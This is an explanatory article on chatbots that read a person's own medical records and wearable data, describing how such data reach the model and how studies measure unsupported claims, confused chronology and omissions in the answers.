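# Language models that read a person's own health data: invented medical claims and how grounding is tested

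## What does it mean for a language model to be grounded in a person's health data?

Many people now put health questions to chatbots built on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. In 2026 the big American AI companies began letting users connect these chatbots to their own medical records, laboratory results and fitness trackers. Hospitals have turned on similar assistants inside the systems that hold patients' charts. These tools produce both general medical statements, which are the same for every reader (statins lower cholesterol), and statements about one person (your cholesterol fell in March). Grounding applies to the second kind. A statement about a person is grounded when that person's own data support it and the model's output depends on those data.

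### Models and records

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict what is likely to come next in a passage. The model answers a question by generating one token at a time, taking into account all the text so far. Tokens can be short words, parts of longer words, digits or punctuation. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once, and the question, the earlier conversation and any attached records must all fit within it. A multimodal model also accepts input other than text, such as images or sensor readings.

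Every sentence of a model's answer depends on both the patterns it learned in training and the contents of its context window. Unless a developer adds citations, the output doesn't show which words came from the patient's chart and which reflect what charts usually contain.

An electronic health record (EHR) contains the notes, codes, medications, results and images that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. A personal health record (PHR) is a copy of health data that the patient manages and can share with an app or chatbot. *HealthEx*, Anthropic's directory page for software that fetches patients' records for the chatbot Claude, lists separate tools for medications, laboratory results, vital signs, allergies, immunisations, conditions and the care plan. Wearable data come from a watch or ring and mostly cover activity, sleep and heart rate.

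Health records vary widely in length. In the Google Research study *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,945 de-identified records from nine American health systems and joined each patient's clinical notes in date order. The records averaged 12,921 words, or 23,178 tokens, but half had about 6,000 words or fewer, and the largest had 130,608 tokens. The researchers also made a short version of each record, averaging 269 words, that listed age, sex, race, diagnoses and current medications. They had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash model answer health questions with no record, with the short version, and with the full notes.

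One of the questions was about the significance of tachycardia, a fast heartbeat, and the researchers paired it with the record of a 16-year-old girl. Without her record, the model gave a competent general explanation. With the full notes, it gave her pulse at a recent visit (105 beats a minute), connected it with her weight loss and fatigue, and went through the blood tests her doctor had ordered. On a scale from −1 to 1, clinicians rated the helpfulness of answers at 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the short version and 0.49 with the full notes. But a more personal answer can also contain more errors, because the pulse, the visit and each of the tests are claims about her that her chart may not support.

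### Support and truth

Sayres and colleagues define groundedness strictly, requiring every fact about the user to trace back to the record, down to the date, value and unit. A correct blood-pressure reading with the wrong date therefore fails.

The standard concerns the relation between a claim and the record. Truth concerns the relation between a claim and the patient, and the two come apart more often than one might expect. Take an invented patient, Ana, aged 61. Her record contains a blood test from March with an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 7.4%. It lists lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, as a current medication, although she gave it up in May and never told the clinic. There is no eye examination in it, because she had hers at an optician's whose files never reach the hospital; the result was normal. There is no mammogram in it either, because she has never had one. Ana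 connects the record to a chatbot and asks for a summary of her health, and the answer includes these claims:

| Claim in the answer | Does the record support it? | Is it true of Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| Her HbA1c was 7.4% in March | Yes | Yes |
| She takes lisinopril | Yes | No, she stopped in May |
| Her last eye examination was normal | No | Yes, by luck |
| Her last mammogram was clear | No | No, she has never had one |

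A model that followed the record faithfully would still have made the error about lisinopril. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that a medication may remain listed after the patient has stopped taking it, and advises users to correct the list and check important details against the original source. However, judging whether a claim is supported requires checking the whole record. If a nurse had noted in June that Ana was off the drug and the answer still followed the old medication list, the record as a whole would contradict the claim, and the model would be at fault.

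Copying a record faithfully is not always enough either. Real records contain contradictions and physically impossible entries, such as a height that jumps between visits, and a good clinician would query them. Sayres and colleagues score how answers handle gaps and conflicts in the data separately from groundedness. That seems right, because an answer can accurately repeat a bad entry.

The claim about Ana's eye examination was correct and did her no harm, but nothing in her record supports it. A model that fills in "normal" wherever a result is missing will often be right, because many results are normal, but it will be wrong for the patients who most need to know. The claim about her mammogram has no support in her record either, and both are stated with equal confidence, so Ana can't tell them apart.

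Lucky guesses are also why a grounded claim must depend on the data as well as match them. Metformin is a very common diabetes drug, so a model could guess that a 61-year-old with diabetes takes it. If her chart does list metformin, the chart supports the claim, but the claim is grounded only if the answer would have been different had the chart listed something else. You can't tell that from a single answer, and even a careful study can mistake a guess for a grounded claim. In the Google experiment, the raters always had the full notes, even when the model had received only the 269-word summary, so they could have rated a guess from the summary as grounded if it happened to match the full notes.

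### What examination scores leave out

A medical exam question typically describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the next step. The question supplies all the facts about the patient, and they are assumed to be correct. A high score shows that a model's answers agree with medical knowledge, but it doesn't show which row of Ana's table a claim belongs in. That depends on her chart and her life, which no answer key contains. A model could score 100% and still produce the sentence about her mammogram, because that sentence contains no medical error. Women her age do have mammograms, and many of the results are clear.

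One of Sayres and colleagues' measures comes close to general medical accuracy, although they did not use examination questions. Clinicians rated answers to 95 questions for agreement with the medical consensus, again on a scale from −1 to 1. The means were 0.90 with no record, 0.94 with the short summary and 0.91 with the full notes, so the score was near its maximum throughout and hardly depended on whether the model had the patient's data. Yet when the model had only the short summary, it made up findings in answer to a question about a mammogram. With the full notes, its answer correctly stated that the results were missing from the record.

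Better medical knowledge might even make such inventions harder to spot. A fabricated laboratory value that no doctor would believe does little damage, but one that fits the patient's age, diagnoses and medications will probably go unnoticed.

### The trouble with "hallucination"

All of this is usually called hallucination, but people use the word for quite different things. Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026) apply it to "fluent but false outputs" in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, so the lisinopril claim is a hallucination and the eye-examination claim isn't. Sayres and colleagues use it for information that is not in the record, which makes the eye-examination claim a hallucination but not the lisinopril claim. Only the mammogram claim is a hallucination under both definitions. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports progress on "factual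 hallucinations" in the announcement of its healthcare tools, where the phrase refers to errors about the world in general and no patient's chart is involved.

The physician Bahamonde (2026) argues in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that hallucinations blur the distinction medical notes make between what someone observed, inferred and verified. An unverified statement may still be true.

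The definition of grounding matters when interpreting hallucination rates, because two studies may both report a 5% rate while counting almost entirely different kinds of sentences as hallucinations.

Two narrower terms avoid the confusion. An *unsupported claim* is a statement about the patient that the supplied data do not back, whether or not it is true. A *fabricated finding* is an unsupported claim that asserts a specific clinical fact, such as a test value, a diagnosis or a lesion. The claims about Ana's eye examination and mammogram are both fabricated findings, even though one is true. A statement that she has been looking after herself well would be an unsupported claim, but too vague to be a fabricated finding.

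An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact that is in the data but missing from the output. In the Google study, one patient's notes recorded a possible exposure to syphilis in an earlier year, but the answer to a question about the common signs and symptoms of syphilis didn't mention it. Every sentence in such an answer can be accurate and well supported, so checking each claim will not reveal the omission.

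### How many people use these tools

The health-policy research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults in February and March and found that 32% had asked a chatbot about their health in the past year. Of those users, 41% had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes (figures cited by Sayres and colleagues). Uploaders made up 13% of all adults and 19% of those under 30. Among the people who had asked a chatbot about their health, 28% said a major reason was that their test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a clinician. They were therefore reading the chatbot's account of a result with nobody at hand to correct it.

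Other polls give different totals, largely because they ask different questions. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, a Pew Research Center report (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026), found that 22% of adults get health information from chatbots. Its survey was conducted in October 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. By June 2026 Pew was asking about eight specific reasons for using a chatbot, including understanding laboratory results, which was among the common ones. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of adults had used one for at least one of these reasons. Of these users, 29% were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% were somewhat comfortable,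 and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable. The trend is clearer in polls that repeat the same question. A second KFF poll, published in June 2026, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

People can now connect health records and apps directly to a chatbot instead of uploading files by hand. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, with a waitlist, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026). On July 23 it began rolling out the successor, Health in ChatGPT, to adults in the United States, including those on the free plan. They can connect Apple Health, records from supported hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the laboratory-testing company Function Health. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, but it doesn't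 say how many have connected a record.

Its rivals released similar tools in the same months. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on January 11 and let paying subscribers in the United States connect their medical records through HealthEx. Amazon had put its Health AI assistant in the One Medical app, and in March it opened the assistant to all its American customers (The Next Web, *Amazon's Health AI is now open to all US customers*, 2026). Microsoft opened a waitlist for Copilot Health on March 12. Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing Copilot Health* that it draws on visit summaries, medication lists and test results from more than 50,000 American hospitals and provider organisations, and on data from over 50 wearable devices. Google took its Health Coach out of preview on May 19. It works mainly from fitness and sleep data, though users in the United States can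 add their medical records.

Companies often use the word "grounded" to market these products. OpenAI promises responses grounded in the user's own information, and an Anthropic product lead told Fortune (2026) that people would get answers "grounded in their own health history". Neither company gave a rate of unsupported claims about connected records in its launch announcement.

The American government has encouraged companies to connect assistants to health records. The *Patient Facing Apps* page of CMS, the agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, includes a pledge by companies to build assistants that can read personal records with the patient's consent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft AI and OpenAI are among the early adopters.

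Epic is the central company inside hospitals, with 43.7% of the American market for acute-care record systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Its assistant for clinicians, Art, summarises patients' charts at more than 300 health systems. Another assistant, Emmie, answers patients' questions from their own charts inside MyChart, Epic's patient portal. Sutter Health was the first to turn on that feature, in March 2026. Abridge (2026) competes with Epic in hospitals that use Epic's record system, selling clinicians an assistant connected to the patient's chart. It reported in August that more than 300 health systems had adopted the assistant since April.

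## How do a person's records, scans and sensor readings get into the model?

A language model processes text as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. A chart, an X-ray or a month of heart-rate readings has to become part of that sequence before it can affect the answer. Developers can write the data out as text, train a separate network to convert them into vectors, put the whole record into the context window, or give the model tools for searching the record and running calculations on it. A single product may use several of these methods. Each method loses some of the data, and the model will usually write a fluent answer even when the lost part mattered.

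### Writing the data out as text

The simplest method turns each entry in a table into a short phrase and puts the phrases in the prompt. *Multimodal LLMs for health grounded in individual-specific data* (Belyaeva, Cosentino and colleagues, 2023) describes HeLM, an early system that used this method to estimate disease risk for participants in UK Biobank, a large British research database. The prompt asked a Google language model to predict whether a patient had a condition, then listed the patient's body mass index (BMI), age and sex in the form "bmi: {28.9}. age: {67.0}. sex: {male}." It ended with "diabetes: {" so that the model's next words would be the prediction.

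The researchers calculated how likely the model was to continue with "yes" or "no" instead of letting it write a reply. A continuation's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" a probability of 0.54, with the rest spread over other continuations. The log-likelihoods are then −2.81 and −0.62. Dividing 0.06 by the total for the two answers, 0.60, would give a risk of 10%. Belyaeva and colleagues used the log-likelihood of "yes" directly as the risk score, which is enough to rank patients by risk.

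They judged the ranking by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't measure whether a stated risk of 10% is accurate.

With no training on the task, the model reached 0.70 for both diabetes and hypertension. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 0.74 for both after the researchers fitted it to data from 10,000 people. The language model could do this because its training text contains a lot about how age, sex and weight relate to these diseases. For migraine, it weighted those three facts quite differently from logistic regression, probably because it had learned little about their relation to migraine.

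This kind of score depends on the patient's numbers but describes people like the patient. If a chatbot reports it as "you have diabetes", the answer contains a fabricated finding.

When the researchers added eleven more items, including cholesterol, smoking and sleep habits, the untrained model predicted diabetes less well, although the same items slightly improved logistic regression. They concluded that writing out a complex set of numbers as text doesn't convey all the information in them.

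A text prompt can also omit relevant details. HeLM's prompt, for example, gave no date for the BMI. In *Health-LLM*, Kim, Xu and colleagues tested 12 language models on wearable data and found that adding context to the prompt improved performance by up to 23.8%. The context included user details, timing information and general health knowledge, and the health knowledge made a significant difference. This result is slightly awkward for work on grounding, because a prompt can improve predictions without including anything more about the person.

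The short profiles that Sayres and colleagues made from full records show how easily a summary can mislead. One lists an 88-year-old woman's past conditions as a colonoscopy, a hysterectomy and "Stroke (Mother)". Only the word in brackets shows that the stroke was her mother's, and some answers in the study did attribute a relative's condition to the patient. Another profile lists metformin among a 25-year-old's current medications, but the entry mentions only a plan to treat her polycystic ovary syndrome with it, so an answer that says she takes metformin would match the list but might be wrong.

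### Learned encoders

Some data don't convert well into words. A spirogram, for example, is a curve that shows how fast a person breathes out during a lung test. For such data Belyaeva and colleagues trained encoders, networks that turn an image, signal or table into vectors the language model can process alongside words. In HeLM every position *i* in the input has a vector xᵢ, which comes from one of three places:

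- xᵢ = γ(wᵢ) if the position holds a text token wᵢ
- xᵢ = φₛ(sᵢ) if it holds spirogram data sᵢ
- xᵢ = φₜ(tᵢ) if it holds data from a table tᵢ

Here γ is the language model's ordinary lookup table, which gives each token its vector, and φₛ and φₜ are the encoders. All the vectors have the same length, so the language model can process them as one sequence. The spirogram and the table each became six vectors. The researchers kept the language model's weights frozen and trained only the encoders, to make the model more likely to give the correct "yes" or "no".

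The researchers greatly compressed the spirogram before giving it to the model. The device recorded the volume of air every 10 milliseconds, and they turned the recording into a curve of 1,000 points. A network that they had already trained to predict asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease reduced the curve to 128 numbers, and a second network converted those numbers into the six vectors. The vectors therefore mostly keep information that helps to predict those two diseases. They might not show whether a patient coughed halfway through the test, but the model could still give her an answer if she asked.

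On 2,289 people whose data it hadn't trained on, HeLM predicted asthma with an AUROC of 0.75 when it had both the table and the spirogram. A version of the language model that had only the table scored 0.49, which is no better than chance, so the encoder did get useful lung data into the language model. But the 0.49 comes from one way of using the table, in which the researchers wrote it out as text and trained a fixed set of extra vectors to go in front of it. A much simpler model that combined the 128 numbers with the table, without a language model, did about as well as HeLM, so the language model didn't improve the prediction.

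The reason to use a language model is that it can discuss the result, but HeLM did this badly. The researchers gave it a spirogram and asked whether the person had asthma and which exercise it would recommend. For a person without asthma, it answered "Swimming. The answer: no." They attribute this to training, which they say had tied the encoder's vectors to a yes-or-no format. They also tried writing HeLM's estimate into a sentence ("I have a p% chance of having asthma") and passing it to a second language model. The exercise advice then varied sensibly with the risk. However, the second model received only the percentage, so anything it added about the lung test itself would have been unsupported.

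### How a scan reaches the model

Many vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text, have the same basic design. HeLM's design comes from PaLM-E, a Google model for robots.

The software first resizes the image and cuts it into small squares called patches. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for a patch of lung also reflects what surrounds it. A smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model receives them and the words of the question as a single sequence. Some developers train all the parts together. Others attach an existing vision encoder to an existing language model and train mainly the projector.

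Scans can lose detail when they are shrunk to fit the encoder. An encoder that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, for example, may cut each one into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A chest X-ray may be more than 2,000 pixels wide, and shrinking it to that size merges about 35 original pixels into each new one, which may erase a hairline fracture or a very small nodule. Newer models often divide a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately, which keeps more detail but takes up more of the context window. A CT scan can contain hundreds of slices, each with more shades of grey than an ordinary image file can hold, so somebody has to choose which slices and what brightness range to give the encoder.

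The vectors also carry no labels such as "nodule, 8 mm". The language model has to supply the words, and its training makes some words likely regardless of the image. Models can even describe a scan that nobody uploaded. Chest radiology reports nearly always comment on heart size, so a model will probably comment on it too, even if the vectors contain little information about it.

### Wearable data in Google's PH-LLM

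Google's Personal Health Large Language Model (PH-LLM) received wearable data as text when it gave advice, and through an encoder when it predicted how people had answered questions about their sleep quality. The text listed daily readings and averages for up to 30 days. Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues (2024) built the model by training Gemini Ultra 1.0 further on sleep and fitness coaching, as they describe in *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model*.

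For that task, the researchers began with 20 measurements a day over 15 days, or 300 values for each person. They filled any gaps with the population median and removed readings extremely far from it. Then they calculated the mean and variance of each measurement, and a small network turned the resulting 40 numbers into two vectors.

A mean and a variance don't depend on the order of the days, so someone who slept badly for a week and then recovered can have exactly the same 40 numbers as someone who slept well and then began sleeping badly. If an answer describes a trend, the trend can't have come from the two vectors. The filled gaps are more worrying because they put invented data into the model's input. If a man leaves his watch in a drawer for three days, the model receives a heart rate typical of other people for those days.

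Adding the encoder gave better predictions than text alone for 12 of the 16 questions but, as with HeLM, the result was no better than logistic regression. Designers can build an encoder that keeps the order of events. *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attaches a time to each stretch of sensor data and each event in the medical record. Its model makes predictions and doesn't write text, so it is still unclear whether a chatbot would make good use of the extra information.

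PH-LLM is best known for its results on coaching. Google's team assembled 857 case studies from real users' data, 507 on sleep and 350 on fitness. They used 757 to develop the model and kept 100 for the final comparison with human experts. Other experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, including whether it used the person's data correctly and whether it made things up. On sleep, the human experts' answers averaged 4.75, PH-LLM's 4.61 and the original Gemini's 4.51. On fitness, neither model differed significantly from the experts overall. Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues (2025) report similar overall results in *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching*, the version published in *Nature Medicine*.

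The ratings were so high for everyone that they hardly distinguished good answers from very good ones. The rate of made-up statements didn't differ significantly between the two models and the human experts. The task may partly explain the made-up statements, because it required the writer to say why a person was sleeping badly, and the experts complained that they often couldn't tell from the data. A watch doesn't record that its owner works night shifts or has a new baby. Without such information, a person or model that names a cause is likely to make an unsupported claim.

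Training can teach the same habit. Gemini drafted the answers used to train PH-LLM, and experts corrected them. Cosentino and colleagues suspect that some of the fitness answers still misused the person's data. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) requires machine-written training examples to agree with the person's records and be traceable to evidence in them.

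### Putting the whole record in the context window

Long context windows let developers give the model the full notes instead of a summary. The full notes that Sayres and colleagues gathered averaged about 23,000 tokens, 31 times the 742-token average of the short profiles, but notes of that length fit easily into a current model's context window.

People who are seriously ill have much longer records. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRIE, a test built from the notes of 68 Stanford patients who had each been admitted to hospital. The patients had a median of 400 notes, and one had 9,319. In the most extreme case, a fact needed to answer a question was about seven million tokens back in the record.

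When a record is too long for the model's context window, the usual solution is to include only the most recent notes. In one study, researchers asked about the plan for a patient's first episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and GPT-5.4 couldn't find it because the note was too old to fit. They scored answers by recall, the share of the facts in a clinician-checked answer that also appeared in the model's answer. The best recall with this method was 0.78, by Claude Opus 4.7. Across all the models, recall was 0.16 lower when the oldest relevant fact was more than 180,000 tokens back.

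A model can also fail to use a fact that fits in its context window. Clinicians often copy text from old notes into new ones, so a finding from years ago may appear in a note dated last week. One of the Stanford patients had a history of myelofibrosis, a bone marrow disease. When asked about the latest bone marrow biopsy, the model contradicted itself about whether there had been one, although the report was in its context window.

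In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the extra text by asking questions about hospital patients and supplying either the whole history or only the notes that contained the answer. On questions that drew on several discharge summaries, one model, Qwen2.5 32B, scored 76.0 for correctness with the relevant notes and 67.9 with the whole history. It is a fairly small and old model, and newer ones probably lose less, but the biopsy case involved a far stronger one.

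The same researchers also tested the four models without any notes. On multiple-choice questions about particular patients, the models picked the right answer 51% to 59% of the time, compared with 79% to 91% when they had the full history. The researchers attributed this to memorisation, though clues in the wording of the options could also explain it. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions without the notes, they scored below 10 out of 100. Multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence that a model is using the patient's notes.

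Stanford's hospitals use the long-context approach in ChatEHR, an assistant that their staff built. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A clinician opens a tab in the patient's chart and chooses which types of data to include, such as notes, laboratory results or medication orders, and how far back to go. The software then assembles the record, mostly in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. It counts the tokens and picks a model whose context window is large enough. If none is, it splits the record into chunks and processes them in parallel. Splitting matters in practice because only about 35% of queries came to less than 120,000 tokens.

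Information can be lost when a clinician chooses which records to include. If they select only the past year, an operation from three years ago is left out, and the model can't detect the omission. Splitting the records into chunks can also lose information, because no single chunk contains the whole history. Two scans that need to be compared can end up in different chunks, and a question like "has she ever had surgery?" can be answered reliably only if the software correctly combines the results from every chunk.

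### Searching the record

Retrieval gives the model only selected parts of a long record. According to *EHR-RAG* (2026), the most common design searches once and then answers. AlMannaa and colleagues describe a fairly thorough version that splits the notes into passages of 512 tokens and searches them in two ways. A keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. A search by meaning uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into vectors, then scores each passage by how closely its vector's direction matches that of the question's vector.

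The software then merges the two rankings. Each passage gets 1/(k + rank) from each list, where k is a constant, and the software adds the two numbers. If k is 60, a passage that comes first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.031. Another model reorders the highest-scoring passages, and the software puts the top ones in date order before passing them to the language model.

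On BRIE, searching by meaning matched or beat the recall of a full window while using 69% fewer tokens on average. It also found the bone marrow report, which showed normal function and so made a relapse less likely. Its recall was 0.13 lower on questions that needed facts from several visits than on simpler ones, and the gap was 0.20 when the model ran a series of its own keyword searches. Similarly, AlMannaa and colleagues found that on 41 questions about changes over time, the full history gave the better answer in 54% of cases and retrieval in 37%. Retrieval may return two blood pressure readings but miss the change of medication between them.

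Retrieval can also cause the model to say falsely that a patient has no history of a condition. Suppose Ana, the invented patient from the lisinopril example, had a clot in a leg vein in 2014, and the only note about it says "L DVT", for left deep vein thrombosis. She asks the chatbot whether she has ever had a blood clot. The keyword search for "blood" and "clot" misses the note. The search by meaning ranks it thirtieth, below recent notes about her blood pressure and blood tests. The software passes only the top ten passages to the model. None of them mentions a clot, so the model writes, "You have no history of blood clots."

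The system has established only that ten passages don't mention a clot. The claim that Ana has no history of clots is justified only if the search would have found any mention of one in her record and the record would include any clot she has had. Nobody has checked either assumption. Models also readily produce this wording because doctors' notes are full of phrases like "no history of".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 patients who ask this question have a clot in their records, and that the search finds 80 of them. The chatbot tells the other 920 patients that they have no history of clots, and it is wrong about 20. That is only 2% of all the patients, but it is a fifth of those who have had a clot. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe them a contraceptive pill that contains oestrogen would need to know about the clot.

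It is hard to say how often models deny facts that are in the record, because Cahoon and colleagues counted missing facts, and an answer can omit a fact without denying it. In a sample of answers to 50 queries, they found that 99.2% of the statements were faithful to the record, which suggests that models omit facts far more often than they deny them. Patients may not notice the difference, because a summary that lists four of five past illnesses reads much like a statement that there were only four.

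### Searching and calculating with sensor data

A year of watch readings poses the same selection problem. *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data* (Lu, Abbasian and Rahmani, 2026) organises the data as a network in which each point is a measurement, such as heart rate or sleep, and each link is weighted by how strongly two measurements are related. A language model identifies the measurements and time period that the user's question concerns, and rates how open the question is from 0 to 1. "Do you think I am stressed?" is fairly closed, while asking for the reasons is open. The system then retrieves those measurements and the neighbours most strongly linked to them.

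Part of each weight reflects recent readings. This part equals (2η − 1)ζ + (1 − η), where η is the openness of the question and ζ is how unusual the neighbouring measurement has been lately. It reduces to ζ for a fully open question, which puts the most unusual measurements first, and to 1 − ζ for a fully closed one, which puts the steadiest first. The ordering for closed questions seems risky, because a user who asks whether she is stressed could get an answer based on her steady step count, while her resting heart rate, which has just jumped, is left out of the prompt.

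The other part of the weight reflects long-term relationships. A language model makes the initial estimates, experts check them, and the system updates them with data from other people and then from the user. A statement such as "stress is affecting your sleep" may therefore be based largely on what is true of other people. Raters preferred this system's answers to those of simpler methods about 70% of the time, but a preferred answer can still contain unsupported claims.

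Language models are also unreliable at calculating averages and trends from long lists of numbers. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026) have the model write a program to do the calculations instead. Their system turns a question like "am I getting more fit?" into a plan for a statistical analysis, translates the plan into Python code, runs the code on the user's data and revises it if it fails. The resulting figure depends on the user's data, as grounding requires.

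The plans scored an average of 75.6% on experts' criteria, compared with 53.7% for plans from the underlying Gemini model. The largest gap was in checking whether there were enough data to answer the question, where Gemini alone scored 5.3% and the new system 66.5%. This check is important because an average based on three nights looks as exact as one based on thirty.

The code passed 75.5% of the researchers' tests at the first attempt and 79.0% after up to five rounds of correction, so about one test in five still failed. Crashes do little harm, since the system can detect them and try again. Errors that don't stop the program are harder to catch. For example, a program might count days when the user left her watch in a drawer as days with no steps. The model would then report the program's result accurately but wrongly tell her that she has become less active.

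## What false claims do models make about a patient's record?

Models sometimes invent test results or report old prescriptions as current. These mistakes have different causes, and giving a model more of the record reduces some but increases others. The most detailed evidence comes from the Google experiment in which Sayres and colleagues compared answers written with no record, with a short patient profile, and with the full notes.

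The researchers used 2,257 questions. Roughly 880 were short web searches such as "Is snoring unhealthy?", about 520 came from templates of common chatbot requests, and about 850 were questions that patients had phoned in to their care team. The researchers paired each phone question with the caller's own record and cut the record off at the date of the call, so the model had no information about what happened next. The web searches came from strangers, so Gemini picked a record that could plausibly belong to the person asking. Gemini also filled in the templates with conditions and drugs from real records.

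A judge model (a language model that rates another model's output) scored all the answers against the full notes, and clinicians scored the answers to 95 of the questions. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the judge's helpfulness ratings rose from 0.17 without a record to 0.92 with the short profile and 0.95 with the full notes. The clinicians' ratings rose less. Part of the gain may come from the prompt, because the model received detailed instructions on talking to patients only when it also had a record. But when the researchers added instructions without a record, the answers improved only modestly.

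The judge also looked for particular errors in the answers that used a record. These were some of the main ones:

| Error flagged by the judge | Short profile | Full notes |
|---|---|---|
| Confused chronology | 69 (3.1%) | 162 (5.7%) |
| Claims about the patient without support in the record | 55 (2.5%) | 57 (2.0%) |
| Failure to point out conflicting data | 22 (1.0%) | 66 (2.3%) |
| Failure to point out missing data | 27 (1.2%) | 23 (0.8%) |
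| Neglect of the most relevant facts | 32 (1.4%) | 10 (0.4%) |
| Abnormal results missed or played down | 25 (1.1%) | 10 (0.4%) |

The paper's totals are not quite consistent. It gives the 162 chronology errors as 5.74% of answers, which implies 2,821 answers, more than there were questions. For the short profile, the percentages for the three kinds of question imply about 2,220 answers, so the 69 errors are 3.1% of answers, not the 2.79% given in the paper's text. Most of the other short-profile counts in the table come from the same back-calculation. Chronology errors increased despite these discrepancies. If there had been exactly 2,257 answers in each condition, they would have risen from 3.1% to 7.2%. The counts are still approximate, because the judge and the clinicians often disagreed about which checks applied to a question.

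These rates are low for a single answer, but the chance of getting an unsupported claim grows with each question. If 2% of answers contain one and the errors are independent, someone who asks 20 questions has about a one in three chance of getting at least one such answer.

### Confused chronology

The same drug can appear in dozens of a patient's notes, first as newly prescribed, then as continuing, and finally as stopped, and often only the dates show which entry is current. The prompt stated that the notes were in date order and that the question was about the present, but the model still made more errors about which entry was current than errors of any other kind.

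In one case, dated July 2020, a woman asked whether she needed blood tests before an appointment in September. She had been in hospital with a broken hip in May, and doctors had replaced her blood pressure drugs with metoprolol and losartan. Notes from June and July showed that she had gone back to her previous drugs. The model described metoprolol and losartan as her current treatment and suggested that the switch to them might be a reason for new tests.

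Another patient asked in November for the results of a culture from the previous Saturday. The model correctly answered that the results weren't in the record. But it linked the culture to an armpit abscess from August and wrote that the patient was currently taking the antibiotic from that visit, although the course would have ended months earlier. The patient would probably notice this mistake, but a clinician reading it in a summary might not.

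A third answer, to a pregnant woman, put her at 18 to 19 weeks. Her record had two January entries giving the stage of the pregnancy. Counting forward from one gives nearly 17 weeks, and from the other about 11 and a half. The answer matched neither figure and included no mention of the conflict between the entries.

That disagreement might not have existed in the original chart. The people who prepared the data replaced real dates with false ones to protect privacy, and Sayres and colleagues describe the dates as scrambled. If the scrambling changed the gaps between events, it made some timelines impossible to follow, and models might do better on records with real dates.

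Other research points to timing as a weakness. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, attribute 64% to 72% of the hallucinations that remained in their tests to faulty reasoning about causes or time. However, they count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, and most of their tasks don't use an individual's record. They tested models on benchmark questions and on published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a doctor has already selected and arranged the relevant facts. Physicians who marked the answers still found errors about the patients, such as an irregular pulse wrongly included in one patient's emergency department findings. The percentage therefore can't be applied to chatbots that read medical records, but it suggests that better medical knowledge alone won't fix the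 problem.

### Invented and misplaced facts

In the Google study, the model invented a detailed mammogram result for a patient who had asked for her results and for advice about her cancer risk. Her short profile contained no mammogram, but the model reported a screening from three days earlier that had found no suspicious masses. It gave the result's official category and described the density of her breast tissue. It also gave her ten-year risk of breast cancer as 2.1%, compared with an average of 3.5% for her age, and named the tool that had supposedly calculated it.

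The full notes contained no such results. They showed that her mammogram was overdue and that her sister had developed breast cancer at 43, which can raise a woman's own risk. But the model had told her that she had just had a mammogram and had less reason than most women to worry.

The instructions may have contributed to this. They required the model to answer directly and not evade the question, but also to explain what was missing when the record didn't contain enough information. Someone who asks for "my mammogram results" assumes they exist, and the most direct reply is to provide them. Sayres and colleagues found that the model tended to invent whole diagnostic histories when it had only the short profile and the question asked for specific results.

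Other unsupported claims started from real data. One person asked about the medication of a sister who had just had a seizure. The record didn't name the drug but listed the dose as two 150 mg tablets twice a day. That is 600 mg a day, but the model gave the total as 1,200 mg. It suggested that the drug might be oxcarbazepine, an epilepsy medicine commonly taken at 1,200 mg a day, so it may have repeated that common dose instead of calculating the total.

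In another answer, the model dated the finding of a small fibroid to June 2019, but an ultrasound had found it in June 2023. The patient's notes did mention 2019, but in connection with a cervical smear. The model also confused one medication with another and attributed relatives' illnesses to patients.

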